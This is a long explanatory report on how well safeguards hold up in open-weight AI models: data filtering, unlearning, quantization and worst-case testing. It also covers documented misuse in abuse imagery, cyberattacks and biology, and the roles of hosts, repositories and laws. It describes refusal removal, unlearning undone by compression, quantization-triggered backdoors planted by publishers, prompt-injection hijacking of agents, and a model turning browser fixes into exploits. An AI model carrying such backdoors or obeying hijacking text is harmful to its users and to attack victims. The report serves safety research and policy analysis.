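The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests and scored close to guessing on questions about biological threats. O'Brien's team then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on texts about those threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.) Casper, who worked on the study, says this was around ten times better than earlier methods that developers apply after pretraining.

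Tse and colleagues point out that a user can't reactivate a capability that a filtered model never learned, but a user can still teach it. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what each model read in its original training, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the text could be harder, because 300 million tokens would fill about 2,500 books of ordinary length, all on a subject whose most dangerous details are hard to find. Casper and colleagues think it's unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

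A user can also skip the retraining and put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien's team found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook passage or scientific paper containing the answer. Many people already connect their local model to a document search, partly to make up for facts lost in compression. The same search can supply facts the developer deliberately left out.

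The user, or the model, still has to find the right document. Human experts are better than novices at finding specialist answers on the web, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, though they knew of no tests on large models. If they are right, a filtered model with internet access would still be less useful to an attacker than one trained on the subject.

Three studies from 2026 extend the work on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, from January, removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserves more of the harmless text. It uses medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In its largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000, and the effect grew with model size. The paper calls filtering the safer option while safeguards added later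 remain weak. It also suggests that the developer of a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one.

Specialised biological models need a separate answer because developers typically publish their weights and people use them to design or analyse molecules. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models that work with protein sequences. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins in particular, and the drop in performance was generally bigger for larger models.

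*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to filtering. The researchers trained models on filtered text and periodically reversed the usual training adjustment to make the models worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1B parameters, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone. The trade-off between suppressing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge improved as models got larger.

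These methods seem to work better on larger models, which is encouraging because larger models learn more from each document and might have needed much stricter filtering. But the language models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. The most relevant evidence from a large model is discouraging. OpenAI filtered material about biological hazards out of the training data for gpt-oss, and its researchers found the filter ineffective. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter a great deal. Developers rarely publish those details, so it's hard to say what went wrong.

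How well filtering works also depends on the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering is better at limiting harmful abilities in a broad field of knowledge than at preventing narrower behaviours. A developer can filter out most of virology, but this makes the model less useful to virologists. Cybersecurity is much harder to filter, because attackers and defenders need the same understanding of software flaws, and a model that knows little about software would have few customers. Training GLM-5.3 to find flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Filtering is therefore least useful in cybersecurity, where open-weight models have made the most worrying progress.

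### Removing knowledge later, and resisting retraining

Developers have to filter training data before an expensive training run, and they may not discover a mistake until the end. They would therefore like to remove knowledge from a finished model. This is called unlearning, and it involves training the model to fail on one subject while preserving its performance on others.

Unlearning usually hides knowledge instead of removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other facts that weren't part of the retraining, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

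In a related approach, developers try to make retraining itself fail. During training, a program repeatedly retrains a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original so that the same attack will work less well next time. But the model is trained only against the kinds of attack its developer thought of, and according to Casper and colleagues, defences that hold against one form of tampering can fail against another.

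Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Outside testers have got much worse results:

| Measure | Retraining it withstood | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical safety training or unlearning | Dozens of steps | Outside researchers |
| Best methods applied after pretraining | Several hundred steps | Outside researchers |
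| Filtered data, 6.9B model | Up to 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | The method's inventors |
| Filtering plus suppression, 1B model | Over 20 times the tokens needed after filtering alone | The method's inventors |

The figures in the last two rows could shrink once outsiders try harder to break these models, as happened with the earlier methods. Filtering is more likely to hold up because it leaves much less hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. The longer-lasting methods applied after pretraining tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a commercial reason not to use them.

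Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures. This might mislead an attacker who would look elsewhere if the model refused. So far, models don't reliably apply the false information to related questions, and changing one belief can disturb others.

Developers can combine these measures. In O'Brien's tests, one unlearning method stopped models from using dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do, but retraining removed that protection. Casper and colleagues knew of no safeguard that still works against someone who both retrains the model and supplies such facts in the prompt.

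### Does compression weaken built-in safeguards?

People who run models at home mostly use compressed versions, so a safeguard that works only at 16 bits would fail in many of the copies they run. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, tested quantized models on toxicity, fairness, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. The 4-bit versions did about as well as the originals, while 3-bit versions were often considerably worse. Ability also starts to suffer at roughly 3 bits. The models tested were much older than the ones people run now.

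CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.AI seems to serve that version to its own customers. The results don't show whether a 2-bit file of the same model refuses as reliably. *Q-resafe* (2025) studied several ways of compressing models and found that quantization can weaken refusals and that some further training on the compressed model can largely restore them. People who publish compressed files could do this training, but most of them compete on size and benchmark scores.

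Unlearning survives compression much less well. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

Compressing a model can undo unlearning, mostly because of rounding. Unlearning changes each weight only slightly. If a weight moves from 0.12 to 0.13 and the 4-bit format stores values in steps of 0.1, both round to 0.1. The compressed file is then nearly the same as it would have been without unlearning. A user could accidentally restore the removed knowledge just by choosing a version that fits on their graphics card. Filtering the training data shouldn't have this problem, because rounding can't restore facts the model never learned.

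Compression can also trigger planted behaviour. Egashira and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that a malicious publisher can prepare a model that passes safety checks at full precision but misbehaves once a user compresses it. This harms the user, who might get insecure code, for example. Safety testers should therefore test the compressed files that people download as well as the official release.

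### Testing the worst case before release

Since a determined user can remove refusals, a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it could do without them. OpenAI tested this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025), its researchers took the role of a well-funded attacker and trained the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

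The modified model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its high-risk threshold. It was slightly better than existing open-weight models at some biology tasks but not meaningfully better at cybersecurity. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This test is much more informative than counting refusals, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI could try only the methods it knew of in 2025, while outsiders can go on improving the published model for years. The test also compares the model with other open-weight models, so the standard changes as new ones are released. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can add up to a large increase in risk. A fixed threshold avoids that problem, provided the developer doesn't raise it when a model gets close.

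Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Government testers don't always run such tests. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Z.AI spent part of its two-week delay strengthening GLM-5.3's safety controls, but a worst-case test would have assumed that users remove them.

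### Guard models that a user can leave off

Developers can also publish a guard model, a small classifier that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Meta released Llama Guard alongside its Llama models. In 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size.

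Small guard models partly solve the memory problem of running a hosted-style classifier at home. Meta compressed a 1B version of Llama Guard to about 440 MB, which leaves memory free even on a laptop. Users can still choose not to run the guard.

Guard models are therefore most useful when the person who controls the machine isn't the person typing. A school can run an open-weight model on its own server with a guard model that pupils can't switch off, and a small company can do the same for a customer chatbot. The school or company in effect becomes a host and regains one of a host's main safeguards, without sending anyone's conversations to an AI developer.

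### Careless users and determined ones

Refusal training is most effective when people run the model unmodified. It may stop a teenager who asks for something dangerous on impulse, and it keeps a business's chatbot from giving advice that would embarrass the business. But it does very little to stop anyone determined to get an answer, since downloading a version altered to remove refusals takes no more skill than downloading the original.

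Some built-in safeguards protect users, who therefore have good reason to keep them. One example is resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document trick an agent into working for an attacker. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system kept improving the attacks, the model held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. Training models to resist hijacking deserves more attention from developers of local models, because the resistance has to work without a host's monitoring and few owners will want to remove it.

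Filtering could also stop some determined people. Those who publish altered models mostly want to remove refusals, and a filtered model without refusals still contains little virology. To add it back, someone would have to collect the missing texts, retrain the model and share the result, which ordinary hobbyists have little reason to do. A person with bad intentions and no training in biology might then have a model that can help them understand a paper they have found but is much less useful for identifying which papers matter. A team of trained biologists, who need the model least, could get around this.

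For cybersecurity, no measure in the weights offers comparable protection. Refusals are easy to remove, and a developer can't filter out attack skills without losing much of what defenders and programmers use the model for.

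## What harm has been traced to models outside a host's control?

The clearest harm so far is child sexual abuse imagery, which offenders make with image models on their own computers. In cybersecurity, there are alarming experiments but few confirmed cases, and the evidence on biology comes only from experiments. Where the model ran matters in each case. A model on a rented server or with a careless host can do as much damage as one on a home computer, but someone besides the user could have intervened.

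### Sexual abuse imagery

The main figures come from *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for abuse images online and gets them removed. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, up 14% on the year before according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. About 65% of the videos fell into the most severe category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the analysts saw.

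These counts depend on where the analysts look, so they are a poor measure of how much material exists. The analysts can't see models and images that offenders keep on offline devices or swap through encrypted networks.

Offenders prefer open image models that run on their own machines, without a host's filters or logs. They can also adapt these models with a LoRA, a small, easily shared file of extra weights that they can train on an ordinary laptop. In December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 custom models on one dark web forum, and some imitated identified victims.

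Some of these forums ban members who use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because they fear that the host's records could identify someone. This is unusually direct evidence that logging deters offenders, although here it mostly leads them to offend on a machine without logs. Home computers have been able to run an adequate image model since Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, so the capability lag and the memory shortage hardly matter for this harm any more.

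Hosted models also cause this kind of harm when their safeguards are weak. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature within weeks, but nobody can do the same to copies of Stable Diffusion running on users' own computers.

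Often nobody can tell which kind of model made an image. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed somebody had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software. Others probably come from "nudify" websites, which run the model on their own servers, so the user needs no particular hardware.

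### Criminals' interest in open-weight language models

About a week after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks. One analyst told Axios that attackers no longer needed to buy malicious chatbots and stolen account keys from other criminals, because they could run GLM-5.2 themselves and have it write phishing emails and fraud scripts.

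The forum discussions show interest rather than harm. The consultant who described them added that much of the AI-written malware in real attacks was still poor, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale. GLM-5.2 is also too large for a single home machine, so most criminals who want to run it privately would probably rent a server.

Investigators have seldom been able to name an open-weight model used in a real attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. That model fits on a gaming graphics card, but the attackers used it through Hugging Face's hosted service, which could have cut them off. A month later the security company ESET reported ransomware built around gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, running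 on a private machine, but the ransomware was a prototype by researchers at New York University.

### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

The best evidence of what an open-weight model could do for an attacker comes from an experiment. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, identify the flaw, and exploit it in the meantime. This used to take weeks, and few experts could do it. WannaCry, a destructive ransomware outbreak in 2017, began 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used.

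Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only what an outsider could have known when each new version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

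The six successes aren't independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same further, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the version of 27 October, so later versions should be harder to attack. The $1,000 also excludes preparation. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, and about as much on Google's Chrome without a successful attack.

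Anthropic had studied the same problem with its own closed models in June. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave each model 18 Firefox fixes, one at a time. The two designs differ in ways that affect the comparison:

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Six Claude models, with safeguards off for the public ones | GLM-5.3 |
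| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself | The whole browser |
| Task | Exploit one particular flaw | Find any way in |
| Result | Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 exploited 2 | All six versions |
| Time | Under an hour for the first, about 12 hours for all eight | 12 to 48 hours per version |

An attacker who can choose among several flaws needs only one that works, so GLM-5.3's perfect score doesn't make it better than Mythos Preview. If a model can exploit 8 out of 18 flaws and a new browser version repairs five, the model has about a 95% chance of exploiting at least one of those five, assuming the flaws are independent. But attacking a whole browser is harder than attacking its engine, because the browser has further protections.

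Together, the studies suggest that by the autumn anyone with $1,000 had access to an ability that Anthropic had restricted to vetted defenders in April. That fits the cyber lag of about half a year.

Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through several hosting companies, including Z.AI itself. They described the work as a security exercise, and no host refused or interrupted it. Any of these companies could have noticed, but none did, so it is hard to blame the result on local use.

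### Could someone do this at home?

At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 is too large for any single machine that an ordinary person would own, but it would fit on four linked desktops with 128 GB each, which cost about $14,000 at GMKtec's November price.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that running GLM-5.2, a model of nearly the same size, for 100 million tokens costs $46. At that price, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. If the model writes one token in twenty and reads the rest, it has to write 110 million. The linked desktops could write at most about 13 tokens per second for a single attempt, so the writing alone would take over three months. Running many attempts in parallel might cut this to a couple of weeks, but Mozilla now ships an update every week.

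A rented server avoids the problem. Renting eight data-centre chips for 48 hours costs about $1,150 at $3 per chip per hour, a common price in recent years. Private servers therefore matter much more than home computers for attacks that must happen before an update.

A slow machine is good enough for attacking systems that are rarely updated. Xiao and colleagues point out that attacks on flaws that already had a fix have done most of their damage to systems that are hard to update, such as medical devices and industrial controls. If a device is updated once a year, an attacker can wait three months for a slow machine to finish its work.

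A heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 Flash fits on one 128 GB desktop. A programmer argues on jyn.dev that anyone with some savings can now run it day and night, and that it needs almost no human help to carry out attacks. The first claim is right, but the second needs separate evidence, because the Firefox result came from the full model, and small size and heavy compression both tend to hurt performance most on long tasks like that one.

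### Biology

Among biological dangers, researchers worry most that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Testing this requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet, which early tests of open-weight models didn't do.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) describes a hackathon in which participants pretended to want a pandemic virus and questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version mostly refused. A version the organisers had fine-tuned to be more compliant gave some participants much of the information they wanted. Nobody attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the hackathon couldn't show how much the model had added.

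Two studies from 2026 compared novices who had AI models with novices who didn't. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered biology problems on a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without.

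Those percentages amount to four people and five people, so the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a huge effect. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills that people don't easily learn from text. If so, a model that scores high on written questions is less dangerous than its score suggests, at least for now.

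Both studies used closed models run by hosts. On general tests, open-weight models have since overtaken the best closed models of mid-2025, and even Qwen3.8 27B, which runs on a gaming card, beats them on graduate-level science questions. So a novice at home could now get roughly the kind of help the laboratory trial measured, with fewer refusals. However, small models are weak on obscure facts, and practical biology involves many of them. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss doesn't show how much a novice would gain either, because it measured what the model could do by itself rather than what a person could do with it. A laboratory trial with a current open-weight model would be expensive but more useful than another set of written questions.

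### Why local misuse rarely shows up

Hosts look for misuse on their own servers and publish some of what they find. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic described a Chinese state-backed group that had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. If the group had used a model on its own server, the victims might have noticed the break-ins, but they would have had no simple way to tell whether a model was involved or which one it was.

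Misuse of a locally run model is discovered when the offender makes some other mistake. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of abuse images. They say he sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported the account. Without those messages, the images might have gone undetected.

| Case | Where the model ran | How it came to light |
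|---|---|---|
| Dark web image forums | Mostly offenders' own machines | Analysts read the forums |
| Wisconsin prosecution | The defendant's own computer | Instagram reported the account |
| Grok images | With the developer | Users posted the images publicly |
| LameHug | With Hugging Face, as host | Investigators took the malware apart |
| Spying campaign with Claude | With the developer | Anthropic detected it |

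Differences in detection can greatly distort the record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hosts detect 10% of the misuse on their services, while police and researchers detect 0.1% of the misuse on private machines. A record with 99 hosted cases and one local case would then be consistent with about 1,000 cases of each. Nobody can correct for this difference because the real detection rates are unknown.

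Published cases probably also overrepresent careless attackers, because careful ones are more likely to avoid closed models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for them and block them. The 832 malicious accounts that Anthropic studied show that many attackers still use these models.

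The gap in the record doesn't prove that a lot of harm is hidden. Stolen money and broken hospital systems are visible whichever model helped cause them, so a large increase in total damage should show up eventually. Lambert had made this argument a few weeks earlier in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). By then GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

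A series of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" followed, including critical ones in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. At the end of the month, Lambert still mostly held to the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a costly and turbulent period. But the PHP flaws are weak evidence against open-weight models, because the researchers who discovered them had used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web.

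Lambert also argues that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page and then use the stolen files. This is one reason an impressive experiment in October need not mean many known victims by December. Another is that two months is a short time to investigate crimes.

### Defenders who need a model of their own

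The best-documented case of a model outside a host's control helping is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where GLM-5.2 did the forensic work that hosted models had refused. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. The team then used AI agents to review the attacker's recorded actions in hours instead of days.

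The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, not on a consumer device. In a comment under the disclosure, one reader asked whether Qwen3.6 27B would be enough for a smaller firm, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of NVIDIA's desktop AI machines. Four of them would cost about $18,800 at February's price.

The smaller model may be enough to sort a log. If each of the 17,000 events takes 500 tokens, the log is 8.5 million tokens long, which a desktop processing 500 tokens per second could read in about five hours. Reconstructing a complicated attack from the sorted log is harder, and nobody has published a comparison showing how much a small firm would lose by using the smaller model.

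When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it didn't know what had attacked it and considered both a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). So a closed model under its developer's control carried out the intrusion, and an open-weight model helped with the cleanup. If OpenAI had kept quiet, many people would probably have suspected an open-weight model, and the case might now count as evidence against such models.

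Saxe argues more broadly that defenders are better placed than attackers to benefit from AI. They far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they release it. They also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation without it. Saxe adds that models have been able to write convincing scam messages for years without transforming crime.

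This is a good argument for giving defenders strong models, but many defenders could use hosted ones. Fasano and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, a hosted model, had helped Anthropic's selected partners find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The case for local models is strongest for defenders whom hosts refuse or overlook, and for those who can't send their evidence to a host.

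Privacy also benefits people who have done nothing wrong. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. OpenAI had to keep preserving new conversations until September. A later order required it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users weren't parties to the case. A lawyer or therapist who runs a model locally has no host that could receive such an order, although a court can still demand the files on their computer.

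### What does a local model add?

The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the additional harm it causes compared with the tools people could already use. Counting misuse alone doesn't measure this, because some offenders would have done the same with other tools. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* takes the idea from Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that open models differ from their substitutes mainly in being easy to customise and hard to monitor, features that produce both benefits and harms.

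The paper puts the comparison into a formula. Suppose a group of people without access to a model finds an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that they are still without one after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth *q* to them, releasing it now adds an expected

**q × e^(−λt)**

to what they can do at that date. The faster a group can find a substitute, the less it gains from the release.

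| Group | Rate λ in the paper's example | Chance of having no substitute after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 100% |

With these numbers, withholding a model holds back defenders more than sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights, copy a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. That supports release, but opportunistic attackers gain the most from release because they had the fewest other options. The rates are illustrative assumptions, and each of the paper's four release policies came out best under some combination of the rates and other inputs. The paper's model is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for choosing a policy: how many opportunists there are, how much damage they can do, and how much protection a better-equipped defender provides.

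Opportunists are also the people to whom consumer hardware matters most. Unlike a state agency, someone acting on a grudge or looking for easy money probably doesn't have servers, and is more likely to use a model that runs on a gaming PC. Current evidence suggests that such a model helps them modestly in cybersecurity, where the strongest results need a server. How much it helps them in biology is unknown.

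Local image models as a group have added greatly to the harm from abuse imagery, because they let offenders produce new images of real children in private. One more image model adds much less, since Stable Diffusion and its descendants are already on many computers. A developer could therefore show that its next release has a low marginal risk even in the area where harm is best documented. Better video generation is an exception, as the rise from 13 videos to 3,443 suggests.

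When Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, closed models with similar cybersecurity ability were available only with safeguards or to vetted organisations, so the release helped attackers. Being able to run it privately helped them less, because hosts offered the same model and didn't refuse the Firefox work. If hosts of open-weight models began to check what their customers do, attackers would have a stronger reason to run the model themselves.

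## Who else can enforce limits on local models?

Apart from the user, the companies that host open-weight models are in the best position to limit their use, because most of that use probably still passes through them. DeepSeek, which hosts its own models, reported that they wrote 168 billion tokens in one day in February 2025. A home machine that writes 20 tokens per second for an hour a day produces 72,000, so it would take 2.3 million such machines to match that one host. A few million people own a gaming card with at least 24 GB, and most of them bought it for games. If half a million used theirs for an hour a day, they would write 36 billion tokens. There are many other hosts, and their business has grown a lot since then, so hosts plausibly write more than nine tenths of the tokens. (This leaves out companies that run models on their own servers, whose use nobody counts.)

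The hosted share of misuse could be much lower, since people with something to hide have the most reason to run a model themselves.

### What hosts check in practice

A host can read every request, but hosts vary in how much they check. Amazon runs automated abuse detection on its Bedrock service, which offers open-weight models alongside closed ones. Microsoft applies content filters by default to many of the models it hosts. Together AI, a smaller host, has let customers add Llama Guard. Many small hosts compete on price and privacy and promise not to keep prompts, so they can't look for patterns across conversations. None of the hosts in the Firefox experiment interrupted weeks of work on browser exploits.

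Hosts also do little to pass on a developer's licence terms. Yuskeselieva (2026) argues in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* that cloud intermediaries preserve licence duties in theory but make them invisible in practice. A programmer who builds a product on a hosted model may never see its licence.

Hosts would need a common minimum standard, because customers can switch between them. Customers could easily escape that standard only if some hosts operated in countries that don't enforce it. The standard would cover most individuals who want the strongest open-weight models, because those models don't fit on a home machine. Its coverage would shrink as smaller models improved.

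The other way to run a large model is to rent a bare server, whose owner normally knows little beyond who is paying for it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but it hadn't finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. These checks would make customers easier to trace after a crime but would do little to reveal one in progress.

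### Removing models from public sites

The operators of Hugging Face and similar repositories can see who uploads a file, how the uploader describes it and how often people download it, but not what anyone does with it afterwards. They can delete a model or put it behind an access gate, where the publisher asks for contact details and may approve each person by hand.

Restricting who can download a model works only as long as everyone who gets the weights keeps them private. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had shared the weights publicly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That could work for a few dozen organisations with good security and something to lose from a leak, but LLaMA's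 release suggests that it won't work for thousands of people.

When a site deletes models, users tend to move them to another site. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. But each move makes a model somewhat harder to find, so people who would only use one if it were easy are less likely to do so.

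In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US should ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through repositories and cloud companies. The usual objection is that copies spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary users rarely go. Offshore hosts would remain a gap that only international cooperation could close.

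MacCarthy's argument is much stronger for large models than for small ones. Someone with an illegal copy of a 1.56 TB model still needs a server to run it, and a ban can reach many of the companies that rent servers. But if the model is only 17 GB, they can run it on their own computer without relying on anyone else.

### Models locked inside a device

Apple, Google and Microsoft include small language models in their operating systems. Apps can send text to these models and get an answer, but neither the app's developer nor the user is meant to have the weights.

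Apple opened its model to app developers in September 2025. The model had about 3 billion parameters, most stored at 2 bits each. Apple's software checks inputs and outputs, and its rules forbid developers from trying to get around those checks or using the model for purposes such as pornography. Google's Gemini Nano runs inside an Android system service called AICore, which keeps no record of requests and has no direct internet access. Microsoft's Phi Silica runs on newer Windows laptops and comes with a text filter whose strictness app developers can adjust.

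The makers can use system updates to replace the model on millions of devices without asking each app's developer, which is one of a host's most useful powers. But an update can also break what developers have built on the old model. Apple lets developers train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises the model for their app. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers have to train a new adapter when Apple changes the model.

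The locks aren't perfect. In 2024 people copied Gemini Nano's weights out of a test version of Google's Chrome browser and posted them online. This did little harm, because far better models of that size were already free to download. The locks also currently prevent very little misuse, because anyone who finds the built-in model too restrictive can install another one.

People can easily install unapproved software on a PC or a Mac. On an iPhone, most people can install only what Apple has approved for its App Store, so Apple could in principle ban apps that run unapproved models, but it has allowed apps that let users download open-weight models of their choice. Google requires Android apps that generate content with AI to prevent certain kinds of harmful output and let users report it. But store reviewers miss many apps that cause harm. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a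 watchdog group, found dozens of apps in each company's store that could digitally undress people in photos.

### Laws aimed at users and their tools

The law can apply to people who run models on their own computers, where no company monitors them. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Making or possessing the images was already illegal. The new offence lets prosecutors act against someone who has the tool but has deleted the images, or who trains custom models for others.

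The offence covers tools made or adapted for this purpose. That includes the small LoRA files that offenders share, but not general image models such as Stable Diffusion. Covering those as well would make criminals of millions of artists and hobbyists. Police still have to find the file, usually after a tip or an arrest for something else. The bill also lets border officers who suspect someone poses a sexual risk to children require that person to unlock their devices.

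This approach works poorly for cybersecurity. Britain has long made it a crime to make or supply hacking tools intending them to be used in an offence. But possessing a general model that can find software flaws doesn't by itself show bad intent, because the model has so many legitimate uses. The same is true of a version without refusals, which security staff may need for their work. The law can punish what an attacker does with such a model, but it can't easily ban possession of the model itself.

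### Controls on the harmful act

Some controls work no matter which model a person used, if any. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger cybersecurity for power grids and other infrastructure.

Someone trying to make a virus will often need DNA from a specialist company. Many of these companies check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Members of the industry's main screening group say they account for about 80% of the market. But in a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to MIT researchers who ordered them. Screening is voluntary in most countries, and a buyer can split an order between companies that don't share information about their orders.

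AI can also help people evade the screening. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins had got past the software that several companies used. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening companies can keep updating their software after a model's release, but the model's developer can't fix copies that people have downloaded.

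In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to fix flaws before attackers use them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has usually given federal agencies two or three weeks to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. GLM-5.3 took at most 48 hours to turn Firefox's fixes into an attack, so deadlines set with human attackers in mind look far too long. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws within 24 hours. From December 2027, it also requires them to supply security updates for most products for at least five years. The updates should help with equipment that currently gets none, but devices already in hospitals and factories will stay vulnerable for years.

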